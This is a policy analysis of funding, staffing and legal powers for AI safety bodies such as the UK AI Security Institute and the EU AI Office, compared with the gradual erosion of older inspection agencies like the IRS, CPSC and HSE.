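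Without a statute, it can also be hard to tell who answers for the institute. It began as a directorate of the technology department. By autumn 2026 there was a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, spoke for both that department and the Cabinet Office. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published the same day, carried the names of the institute, the Cabinet Office and the digital department. In a September letter published by UK Parliament, a Commons committee complained that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its request to meet the institute, and that the institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away.

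Campaigners had called for the UK institute to have legal powers long before the White House intervened. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published in 2024, argued that voluntary access did not provide enough assurance that AI systems were safe. In 2025 ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed that the UK institute should become the regulator, and wrote that the government had already promised to put it on a statutory footing.

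The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed proposal in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). The committee, which has members from the three largest parties in England, identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any legal right to examine models, any duty on developers to report incidents and any power to stop a dangerous release. It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

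Under the select committee's plan, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains, ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator, rather than the institute, would enforce the rules. The regulator could pause high-risk training, require independent checks and prohibit a release.

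The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepted that Britain might eventually need a frontier AI regulator, but noted a debate over whether to create one while safety standards were still immature. One option was to give ministers interim powers first. Carla Baker of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that "heavy-handed regulation" could make Britain less competitive.

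A further difficulty is that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, as the committee acknowledged. Parliament could make access for testers a condition of selling a model in Britain, but in September developers would have had to choose between their own government's request and British law. Some might have delayed their British launch instead of handing over the model. A legal right would have strengthened the institute's position, but it would not have guaranteed early access.

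Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on that access. It could help British companies win customers for their checks on AI systems, and study ways to verify what AI agents have done. They admit that helping these companies would require a political decision to widen the institute's mandate, and warn against overstretching its technical staff. They also think it should avoid becoming a research funder, although it already funds some research through the Alignment Project.

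The government has neither committed to new legislation nor ruled it out. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in October, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that serious AI incidents and near misses would be reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident. After Burnham's speech, Downing Street promised an even smaller amendment, for a review of whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

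The committee's division of labour seems better than turning the institute into a regulator, because companies may be more open with testers who cannot punish them. But the division would make the new regulator depend on the institute's evidence, so a cut to the institute would weaken the regulator too.

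## The European Union's AI Office and the institutes of other countries

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has had the legal powers that the UK institute lacks. It is also legally required to supervise every company the law assigns to it, however few staff it has, whereas the UK institute can choose to test less if it is short of testers.

### A regulator inside a department

The AI Office is an ordinary part of the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, and follows that department's yearly management plan. The Commission explained in a footnote to the founding decision that the Office is not a "European Office" in the sense used in the EU's Financial Regulation. The department's managers can move officials into or out of the Office.

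The Office promotes AI as well as enforcing the AI Act. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, two of which, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", do most of the enforcement. The other four cover research excellence and robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health and life sciences. The Office planned five units when it launched in May 2024, according to Eunews (2024), and has since added the health unit.

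The decision that founded the Office did not specify its funding. The Center for Future Generations, a think tank, put the initial amount at €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That was less than half of Britain's initial funding, although both sums also paid for work other than safety.

### What the Digital Omnibus added

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. The Office's new responsibilities under the Omnibus and its powers over general-purpose models both began to apply on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

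The AI Act distinguishes between models and the systems that companies build on them, such as chatbots. The Office was already responsible for the models. The Omnibus made it the only supervisor of most systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. For example, the Office supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority would supervise a small retailer's chatbot built on OpenAI's model. The Office also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines.

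CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions: AI in regulated products, some other high-risk systems, and systems for law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions. National authorities supervise these instead, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

| Date | Rules that authorities can enforce from then | Main enforcer |
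|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Duties of general-purpose model developers, including those whose models pose systemic risks | AI Office |
| 2 August 2026 | Labelling of AI-generated content, and bans on manipulative and other harmful systems | AI Office for systems in its remit, national authorities for most others |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | Same |
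| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring | Same, with the exceptions above |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | National authorities |

The Omnibus, which the Commission presented as simplification, postponed both sets of high-risk rules. This helped companies and national authorities more than the AI Office, because most of the Office's own duties were not postponed. The law also increased the Office's workload.

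The Commission had good reasons to centralise this work. In its November 2025 proposal, which the Council of the EU published, it argued that companies would have one regulator instead of several, and that national authorities were struggling to find specialists. The people who evaluate a model could also help assess products built on it. But these benefits depend on the Office having enough evaluators.

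### The price of the new duties

In the proposal, the Commission estimated that the extra supervision would require the equivalent of 53 full-time staff. It could move 15 from other work in the Office but would have to add 38, because the existing staff were "fully allocated" to carrying out the AI Act as it stood.

| Item | 2026 | 2027 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 contract staff and national experts on loan | €2.43m | €4.86m | Digital Europe Programme, support spending (line 02 01 30 01) |
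| 5 officials | €0.94m | €0.94m | The Commission's administrative budget |
| Other administrative costs | €0.24m | €1.45m | Mostly line 02 01 30 01 |
| Operations | €0.50m | €0.50m | Digital Europe Programme, artificial intelligence (line 02 04 03) |
| Total | €4.11m | €7.75m | |

These figures cover only the added tasks, not the whole Office. None of the money was new. The Commission planned to take the staff costs for 2026 from elsewhere in Digital Europe's support budget, and those for 2027 from the programme's AI budget, which pays for projects to develop and spread the technology. Spending more on supervision therefore leaves slightly less for promoting AI, and the same department is responsible for both.

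The €7.75 million is about 0.004% of the €199.7 billion in spending commitments that The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* reports for the 2027 budget. The EU's seven-year budget framework ends that year. The Commission expected the new duties to cost about €8.2 million a year afterwards, and that money will have to come from the next framework.

### Staff planned and staff hired

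The Office's staff has grown steadily, but more slowly than planned.

| Date | Whole Office | The two enforcement units |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, plan | About 100 | – |
| May 2024, plan | 140 | – |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | – |
| July–August 2026 | About 145 | 71 |
| 2027, plan | – | About 40 more posts |

The Office had about 145 people in August 2026, according to a Commission official quoted in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report by Dagens PS on the start of enforcement. It would have had at least 160 if it had filled all 35 posts by the end of 2025 and nobody had left.

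Counts of the people who work on the riskiest models also differ. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people a few days before the enforcement powers took effect. Some staff may have left in between, or Virkkunen may have included people whom Stan did not. On either count, only a quarter to a third of the Office worked in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models.

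News reports also suggested that new staff would arrive sooner than the Commission expected. On 31 July, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the Office as expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. The Omnibus proposal has the same number of additional staff. But according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026), the Commission expected about 40 posts in the two enforcement units to become available during 2027.

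These are probably the same posts. If so, the hiring is at least six months late, because the Commission's estimate included six months' pay for the contract staff in 2026. Part of the delay may do little harm, since the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. But the Office's new duties began on schedule, and it has had to enforce the labelling rules and the bans since August.

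### Whether the Office has enough people

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model, and it also gets help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Outside experts are useful for difficult evaluations, but they can't do the daily work of handling complaints and checking companies' replies.

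Critics want a much larger permanent staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units should have at least 200 people between them. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph. The posts planned for 2027 would bring the compliance and safety units to about 111 people in total.

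Even that number overstates progress towards Voss's target, because he set the target before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and the Commission asked for the extra staff to do the work the Omnibus added. If the 15 transferred staff come from the two enforcement units, those units will have fewer people for their original tasks than they had in July 2026.

It is hard to say whether 200 is the right number, because nobody had enforced a law like this before. The Commission's target for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was also 200, according to an opinion article in the European Business Review. There is better evidence of a shortage in the Omnibus proposal, where the Commission admitted that current staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision", and that scope has since grown.

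More money alone would not fix the AI Office's hiring problems. Transformer found that the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn millions. The Office also has to follow the EU's rigid pay scales and hire EU citizens, and it faces political pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The UK institute can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. By September 2025, at least two of the AI Office's staff had moved to the UK institute.

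The Office has still attracted some strong candidates, including a researcher from the UK institute and an engineer or specialist from Google, but senior posts stayed empty for a long time. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, about 19 months later.

### The first requests

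The Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, there were two sets:

- Some developers had to answer questions about the safety and security of their models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name them, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.
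- More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules and supply summaries of their training data. They had not published detailed summaries or taken part in the Office's informal talks.

By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Requests like these are a sensible start for a small office. It can send the same questions to 30 companies, and the companies do most of the work. Evaluating even one frontier model takes far more of the Office's time, so the number of evaluations would be a better measure of its capacity than the number of requests.

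A lack of early fines would be weak evidence about the AI Office's staffing. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against several platforms soon after the Digital Services Act applied to them, but fined none in the first year. The team enforcing that act was larger and could draw on years of experience in competition law.

With so few staff, the Office has to choose which risks to pursue first. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wanted it to focus on the few developers of the most capable models. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Dagens PS against devoting all its resources to cybersecurity and loss of control because they were in the headlines. Touzet's priority suits the safety unit, whose specialists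 would be hard to replace. But the Act also protects people from manipulation and discrimination, and if the compliance unit's lawyers moved to frontier models too, the Office would neglect duties that Parliament and the member states gave it.

The criticism has continued since enforcement began. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described the Commission as facing complaints within the EU about the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

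### Institutes in six other countries

Most other national institutes have no enforcement powers and much less money. The table gives the terms on which six governments founded theirs, and none of the sums is a 2026 budget. Current figures are harder to isolate because most of these institutes are small items in a larger host's accounts. The last column shows where to look for them.

| Country and start | Host body | First money and its term | Where to look for the current budget |
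|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Through the host's budget | The economy ministry's funding for the agency |
| Singapore, May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50m for the centre, announced in 2022 | Grants from the infocomm regulator and the National Research Foundation |
| Canada, November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50m over five years from 2024–25 | The department's yearly plan and spending estimates |
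| South Korea, November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Through the host's budget | The science ministry's funding for the host |
| India, announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, in the electronics and IT ministry | About ₹205m over five years for the mission's work on safe and trusted AI | The ministry's budget line for the mission |
| Australia, early 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9m, announced in late 2025 | The department's portfolio budget statements |

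These totals are not directly comparable. Singapore's money was for a research centre that became the country's AI safety institute two years later, so it also paid for earlier work on other subjects. India's was about 0.2% of a ₹104 billion programme that was mostly for computing power, start-ups and other ways of promoting AI.

Canada funded its institute with a fixed-term grant of C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million (roughly US$7 million) a year. The money runs out in March 2029 unless a later budget extends it. The institute opened more than seven months into the first year, and by December 2026 more than half the term had passed. A researcher who joined in April 2027 could count on only two years of funding, and anyone hired later could count on less. A founder could avoid this by requiring a decision on renewal at least two years before the money ends.

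South Korea has given its institute a basis in law, which the US Congress has not done for the American one. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the law took effect in January 2026. It gives the institute a clear remit, including analysing risks and developing ways to evaluate safety. However, it provides that the science minister "may" run such an institute, without requiring it, so a minister who closed the institute would not obviously be breaking the law.

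The same act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry. Someone has to judge the quality of those reports, and the institute is the obvious candidate. Its workload could therefore grow without any change to its mandate or budget.

### The international network

Governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The AI Security Institute lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India is not among them.

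The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety", a word the American and British members had already dropped from their own names. DSIT described the change as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became the network's coordinator. Adam Beaumont, then the UK institute's interim director, said the focus would be on helping partners develop rigorous and practical tests, according to DSIT (2025).

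The new purpose is narrower but easier to achieve, because ten governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run a test. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that the network met again in Seoul in 2026. In July of that year, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) published a guide to the automated evaluation of language models. Shared methods especially help the smaller members, which could not afford to develop all of their own.

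The guide's subject also suited the Americans. NIST describes the US centre's international work as a way to promote American values, and it says the preliminary consensus in San Diego reflected many of the centre's existing efforts, including a draft guide to automated testing. NIST has an interest in claiming credit, but the overlap in subject is clear.

Some governments want an international body with a more explicit safety role. Finland and Norway have proposed one to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed up. Uuk reported in October that the EU supports the idea despite American opposition to international regulation.

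There is no sign that members' budgets changed in response to the network's renaming. Britain had already planned its freeze, and its increase came ten months after the renaming. The US centre's allocation stayed the same. The AI Office's extra posts were for new duties under EU law, and Canada's five-year grant was already running. Each government set the funding through its own budget process and for its own reasons.

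## What years of small cuts did to older inspection agencies

Slow erosion is the loss of a body's capacity through many small cuts or frozen budgets, with no single decision to weaken it. The AI safety bodies are too young to have gone through much of it, but some older inspection agencies have decades of records. Four useful examples are the US tax service, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, and two British regulators, one for workplace safety and one for the environment in England. All four lost funding and did less enforcement afterwards, but it is much harder to show that this harmed the public.

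### The US tax service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects most US federal taxes. Between 2010 and 2018, Congress cut its funding in real terms in every year but one. The cuts totalled 20%, according to *Trends in the Internal Revenue Service's Funding and Enforcement* (2020), a report by the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the budget for Congress. About 70% of the IRS's money goes on staff, so the agency froze hiring in 2011 and offered early-retirement buyouts in 2012.

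| Measure | Change from 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Appropriations in real terms | −20% |
| All staff | −22% |
| Enforcement staff | −30% |
| Revenue agents, who do the most complex audits | −35% |
| Revenue officers, who pursue the most difficult debts | −48% |
| Share of individual tax returns audited | −46%, from 1.1% to 0.6% |
| Share of returns with income above $1 million audited | −63%, from 8% to 3% |

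The IRS cut enforcement more deeply than its other work, and it could not easily replace revenue agents during a hiring freeze. So a 20% budget cut led to a 63% fall in the audit rate for people with incomes above $1 million. Meanwhile, taxpayers filed 5% more returns.

In 2022 Congress tried to reverse the decline by giving the IRS a single grant of $79.4 billion, available until 2031. *Snapshot* (2026), by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS (TIGTA), lists four later laws that cut the grant to $26 billion. Enforcement lost $41.8 billion, 92% of its original share, and had $85 million left by March 2026.

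Congress had intended the grant to add to the yearly appropriation, not replace it. But almost a third of the grant money the IRS had spent by March 2026, about $5.1 billion, went to topping up its ordinary budget. Officials told TIGTA that the appropriation did not cover normal operating expenses. The 2026 appropriation was almost $11.2 billion, slightly less than the $11.3 billion of 2019 even before adjusting for inflation.

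The grant did pay for a burst of hiring. The IRS had 20,098 audit and collection staff at the end of fiscal 2023 and 27,217 a year later, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. By January 2026 it had 17,517, which was 13% fewer than before the hiring began.

That last drop was too fast to count as slow erosion. The Trump administration wanted a smaller federal workforce and offered employees several months' pay if they agreed to resign. Across the whole agency, 31,273 people left in a year, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026). Even after some new hiring, the IRS was 28% smaller, a bigger loss than in the eight years of cuts from 2010 to 2018.

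The IRS may face more cuts. The White House asked for $1.4 billion less for 2027 (Government Executive, *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget*). House Republicans proposed $10.2 billion (The Legal 500, *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline*, 2026), and the Senate's figure is $10.4 billion (MeriTalk, *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*). Until 11 December, a stopgap law keeps the IRS at its 2026 level and protects what remains of the 2022 grant.

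### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees about 15,000 kinds of product, from cots to table saws, and it shrank for much longer than the IRS did. Its budget was $44 million in 1979, according to the magazine Mother Jones. By 2007 the budget had risen to $62.4 million, but prices had almost tripled, so the money could buy only half as much. The staff fell from 978 in 1980 to about 420 in 2007, and the commission expected to have 401 the following year.

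The decline began with a political decision. CBS News reported that business leaders had complained about the agency and that the Reagan administration cut its staff sharply. Later budgets led to further reductions, which were more like slow erosion.

In 2007 companies recalled more than 25 million toys, many of them after tests found lead in products made in China. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, found that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission had 90 inspectors by then. Only 15 of them worked at ports, and one was responsible for toy safety nationwide.

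Congress responded with a bill that offered the commission more money, staff and power. The commission's acting chairman, Nancy Nord, opposed the bill and complained about how many new requirements it contained, according to *No more for product safety, please* (Henn, 2007). She had some reason to worry, though many people found her opposition strange. When Congress later added duties faster than staff under the chemicals law of 2016, the agency responsible fell badly behind.

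After Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in 2008, the commission's budget rose, reaching $118.2 million in 2010, judging from the request described in Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin Chairs Hearing on CPSC Budget* (2010). That was nearly double the 2007 budget but about a tenth below the 1979 budget in real terms. By 2024 the commission had 546 full-time staff, 30% more than in 2007 but little more than half as many as in 1980.

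The commission has since shrunk again, to an estimated 459 staff in 2026, down 16% in two years, according to NewsChannel 5's *Consumer Reports investigation finds federal product safety agency shrinking*. It has also abolished its consumer ombudsman post, which dealt directly with families hurt by products, and has delayed or withdrawn safety rules for portable generators and table saws.

### The Health and Safety Executive

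The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspects workplaces in Great Britain. The grant figures in the table below come from *HSE under pressure* (2023), a report by Prospect, a union that represents HSE staff. The inspection figures come from *Health and safety inspections plummet during coronavirus crisis* (2020), by the campaigning news site Left Foot Forward, and from British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year*, which also gives the prosecution figures. Proactive inspections are visits HSE makes without waiting for an accident or a complaint.

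| Measure | Start of the cuts | End of the 2010s | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government grant | £228m (2010) | £126m (2019) | £185m (2022) |
| Proactive inspections | 21,700 (2011/12) | 18,000 (2018/19) | 16,800 (2022/23) |
| Prosecutions | – | 361 (2018/19) | 216 (2022/23) |

The grant fell by 45% in cash between 2010 and 2019. Rory O'Neill, editor of the campaigning magazine *Hazards*, calculated that even after the later increase, HSE's funding was 43% below its 2010 level in real terms, excluding one-off payments for particular purposes. HSE's total income fell somewhat less than the grant, because since 2012 it has also charged businesses that break the law for its inspectors' time.

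Staff figures are even easier to misread. According to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, HSE had 1,495 frontline inspectors in 2009/10 and 978 in 2017/18. This 35% drop overstates the decline because only the earlier figure includes nuclear inspectors, who moved to a separate regulator. The number fell by 9% up to 2012/13 with nuclear inspectors included, and by 7% from 2013/14 without them. Together, these falls come to about 15%, leaving out any real change between 2012/13 and 2013/14.

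O'Neill gives a similar fall of 18%, from 1,187 inspectors in 2010 to 974. The Open University's *Dangerous Times* gives a fall of 25% from 2010 to 2016, using a different starting figure. So HSE certainly lost inspectors, but probably closer to a sixth of them than a third.

Work also recovers slowly when funding rises. The grant rose by 47% between 2019 and 2022, yet prosecutions fell by 40% between 2018/19 and 2022/23. (British Safety Council gives the fall as 67%, which does not match its own figures.) The pandemic interrupted inspections and probably delayed some cases. HSE also took on extra work after Britain left the EU, and 250 of its staff had only joined in the past year. New inspectors need training before they can lead an investigation, and a prosecution may come years after the accident.

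### The Environment Agency

The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, lost an even larger share of its grant. James Bevan, then its chief executive, said that government funding for its environmental protection work had fallen from about £120 million in 2010 to about £40 million a decade later, a cut of two-thirds before accounting for inflation. Permit fees still paid for some routine regulation, but the agency relied on the grant for much of its enforcement and response to pollution incidents. Its prosecutions fell steeply over the same period.

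The agency also relied on water companies to check themselves. From around 2010, they took their own samples of treated sewage under a system called operator self-monitoring. In 2019 Ofwat, which regulates water companies' prices and services, found that Southern Water had arranged for some of its treatment works to release nothing when samples were due. This left nothing to sample and made the company's record look better than it should have.

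Austerity does not fully explain this, because the agency adopted self-monitoring before the deepest cuts. The agency could also still bring a very large case. Its prosecution of Southern Water for illegal sewage discharges between 2010 and 2015 led to a record £90 million fine in 2021.

Ministers later increased the agency's funding and promised many more inspections of water companies, rising to 10,000 a year from April 2026. But in 2025 the government announced that it would move the agency's regulation of water companies into a single new water regulator, so the agency could rebuild its inspection teams and then lose them to the new regulator.

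### How slow erosion works

An agency's decline often starts when its budget rises more slowly than pay and other costs. For 2008, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission asked Congress for $880,000 more than the year before, an increase of 1.4%. It warned that rising costs would still force it to cut 19 full-time posts, or 4.5% of its staff.

Managers then look for savings that don't require dismissing anyone, and the easiest is to leave posts empty. CBO found that most of the decline in IRS staff between 2010 and 2018 came from ordinary attrition. The agency ended up with almost half as many revenue officers without anyone having to decide that it should. Under a hiring freeze, the skills an agency keeps depend largely on who happens to leave.

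Experienced staff are often the hardest to keep. In the year to January 2026, the IRS lost about 30% of its workforce but 40% of its employees aged 55 or over, according to TIGTA. It also lost 43% of those under 25, so it had fewer people to train and fewer to teach them. The IRS invited 1,262 people who had taken a resignation deal to return, but only 422 had done so by January.

Shortages in one team can then weaken another. More than 11,000 people left the part of the IRS that helps taxpayers, so the agency moved 1,173 employees there from other units for the 2026 filing season. They officially still belonged to their old units, and TIGTA found that more than half of them held senior grades, which often means specialists or supervisors. Many were answering phone calls, a job the agency normally gives to much more junior staff.

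There is weaker evidence that agencies short of staff also replace visits with letters or rely on what companies report. The Environment Agency did rely on self-monitoring, but the IRS did fewer audits of both individuals and corporations without shifting towards cheaper ones. CBO found that the share of individual audits handled by post barely changed between 2010 and 2018, and the share of corporate audits done in person was roughly constant.

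An agency that carries out fewer checks usually finds fewer problems. IRS auditors recommended less additional tax after 2010 because they completed fewer audits. The CPSC's recalls fell from 545 in 1979 to fewer than 200 a year in the 1980s, according to Mother Jones. A legislator could easily take figures like these as a sign of less wrongdoing and cut the budget again.

This last step would make the cuts self-reinforcing, but none of these four records proves that politicians reasoned this way. Such a decline can also stop. Governments eventually gave all four agencies more money, although Congress took back most of what it gave the IRS. The CPSC got its increase only after a scandal involving millions of children's toys.

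### Separating cuts from policy and better tools

Some of the decline would have happened without any budget cuts. In 1981 Congress required the CPSC to accept voluntary industry standards if they were likely to reduce a risk significantly and companies were likely to follow them. This made it much harder for the commission to write binding rules, however many staff it had. Congress changed the law and the budget at about the same time, so no one can say how much of the fall in recalls each change caused.

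British ministers also wanted fewer inspections. In 2011 they told HSE to make about a third fewer proactive visits, and later they exempted many low-risk workplaces. Business groups argued that this would save employers time and let inspectors concentrate on serious cases. Adam Marshall of the British Chambers of Commerce said the change would achieve this "without reducing the safety of workers", according to Eurofound's *Government cuts health and safety inspections*. A consultancy replied that small firms would lose useful advice, since inspections had helped them find problems.

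The figures partly support the idea that policy affected the number of inspections more than money did. Inspections of business premises had fallen by more than two-thirds in the decade before the 2010 cuts, and HSE's proactive inspections rose from 21,700 in 2011/12 to 23,470 in 2013/14 while its grant was falling. But ministers may have found it easier to argue for fewer inspections because they wanted to spend less.

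The CPSC's recent record has a similar problem. The agency lacked a quorum, the minimum number of commissioners needed for formal decisions, until two new members joined, as CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced in September. Without a quorum, it could not advance new rules or vote on enforcement actions, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner* (2026). The lack of a quorum could explain why some safety rules stalled, and extra staff would not have helped with that.

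Technology can replace some lost staff. In fiscal 2025 the IRS's audit revenue fell by 35%, but its total enforcement revenue fell by only 5%, to $93.8 billion, and stayed above the 2023 level. The main reason was automated letters to people who had not filed a return. The IRS sent about 3.2 million of them, after sending none in 2023, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*.

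This was partly a one-time gain, because the IRS was restarting letters it had paused during the pandemic. Automated checks work best when someone else has already reported the income, as employers do for wages. They are much less useful against a business owner who exaggerates expenses, because the IRS has no independent record to compare with the return. Between 2010 and 2018, the IRS also followed up fewer of the mismatches its computers found, because it had fewer people to handle them.

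The CPSC makes the strongest claim to have done more with less. Its spokesman said that the past two years were the most successful in its history, with more recalls, public warnings and notices to take products off sale than in any similar period. A CPSC press release from October 2026 quotes the agency's inspector general praising its leadership for updating old policies, setting measurable targets and creating a centre to identify unsafe products and illegal shipments. He still listed managing resources as a challenge.

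These improvements may well be real, but a recall usually comes after a dangerous product is already in people's homes, whereas a safety rule can keep it from being made. Gabe Knight of Consumer Reports said in Scripps News' *Consumer Reports sounds alarm over federal product safety watchdog* that enforcing existing standards was important but "woefully insufficient", because countless types of product have no specific rules.

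Recall counts are also a poor measure of success because people disagree about whether more recalls are a good or bad sign. Critics of the Reagan administration treated a fall in recalls as evidence of a weak agency. In 2010, Senator Dick Durbin's office called a 75% fall in toy recalls impressive. In 2026, the CPSC presented a record number of recalls as proof that it was effective. All three interpretations could be correct, but confirming them would require separate evidence of how many dangerous products were on sale.

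There is little sign that HSE inspectors became more productive. They made about 22 proactive inspections each in 2013/14 and about 20 each in 2017/18. They may have used their time better by choosing riskier workplaces or spending longer at each one, but visit counts don't measure that.

### Which harms came from a lack of money

The evidence is strongest for tax, because the harm is itself a sum of money. In 2020 CBO estimated that spending an extra $20 billion on audits and collection over ten years would bring in $61 billion, and that spending $40 billion would bring in $103 billion. The first $20 billion would raise about $3 for each dollar spent, and the second about $2. When Congress took back $11.7 billion of the IRS's grant in 2026, CBO expected the government to lose $38.6 billion in revenue by 2035, according to TIGTA, which is more than three times the amount taken back.

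Sarin and Summers (2020) argued in *Understanding the Revenue Potential of Tax Compliance Investment* that even this is too low, because CBO considered too small an investment, left out better technology and income reporting, and assumed that returns would diminish too quickly.

CBO's estimates also exclude deterrence, the tax people pay because they fear an audit. Studies that CBO reviewed found mixed effects. Individuals tended to report more income for several years after an audit, while companies avoided tax more aggressively, probably because they did not expect another audit soon. But companies in general paid a higher rate of tax when the overall audit rate rose. CBO's *How Changes in Funding for the IRS Affect Revenues* treats voluntary payment as largely stable, so in its estimates a change in funding affects revenue through enforcement.

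The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) concluded that the loss of staff appeared to have driven the 2025 fall in audit revenue. The timing fits, since this revenue had risen by 41% the year before, when the IRS was hiring. However, *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, a Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, notes that an audit can take years. Some of the money from 2024 and 2025 must therefore have come from audits that began earlier, and much of the damage from the 120,000 audits the IRS did not open in 2025 will come later. Meanwhile, total tax receipts reached a record $5.3 trillion, so a minister who looked only at the total would have seen no problem.

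The IRS also did fewer compliance checks on charities and other tax-exempt bodies, and withdrew fewer exemptions. The money behind this work is harder to follow, but TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026) attributes most of the decline to changes in the workforce and in how the agency used its resources.

Staff cuts are a plausible but incomplete explanation for the unsafe toys of 2007. One toy inspector could not have checked a market that size, and more inspectors at the ports would probably have found some of the lead paint sooner. But one of the largest recalls involved Mattel toys whose design allowed small magnets to come loose, a fault that port inspectors looking for lead would have missed. Imports had also grown enormously, so even an agency that had kept all its 1980 staff would have had far more to inspect.

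The recovery is just as hard to explain. Toy recalls fell by 75% between 2008 and 2009, and recalls for lead fell by 80%. The 2008 law gave the commission more money, but it also set much stricter limits on lead and required independent tests of children's products. Even without the law, toy companies had a strong reason to be careful after 2007.

HSE does seem to have dropped some investigations into workplace accidents as a direct result of lacking resources. *Workplace accidents increasingly ignored by UK safety regulator* reports this finding from Prospect. Some senior staff privately believed that HSE had become too small to regulate effectively. Prospect has an interest in higher staffing, but a dropped investigation is a specific loss, since the family of an injured worker may never learn what went wrong.

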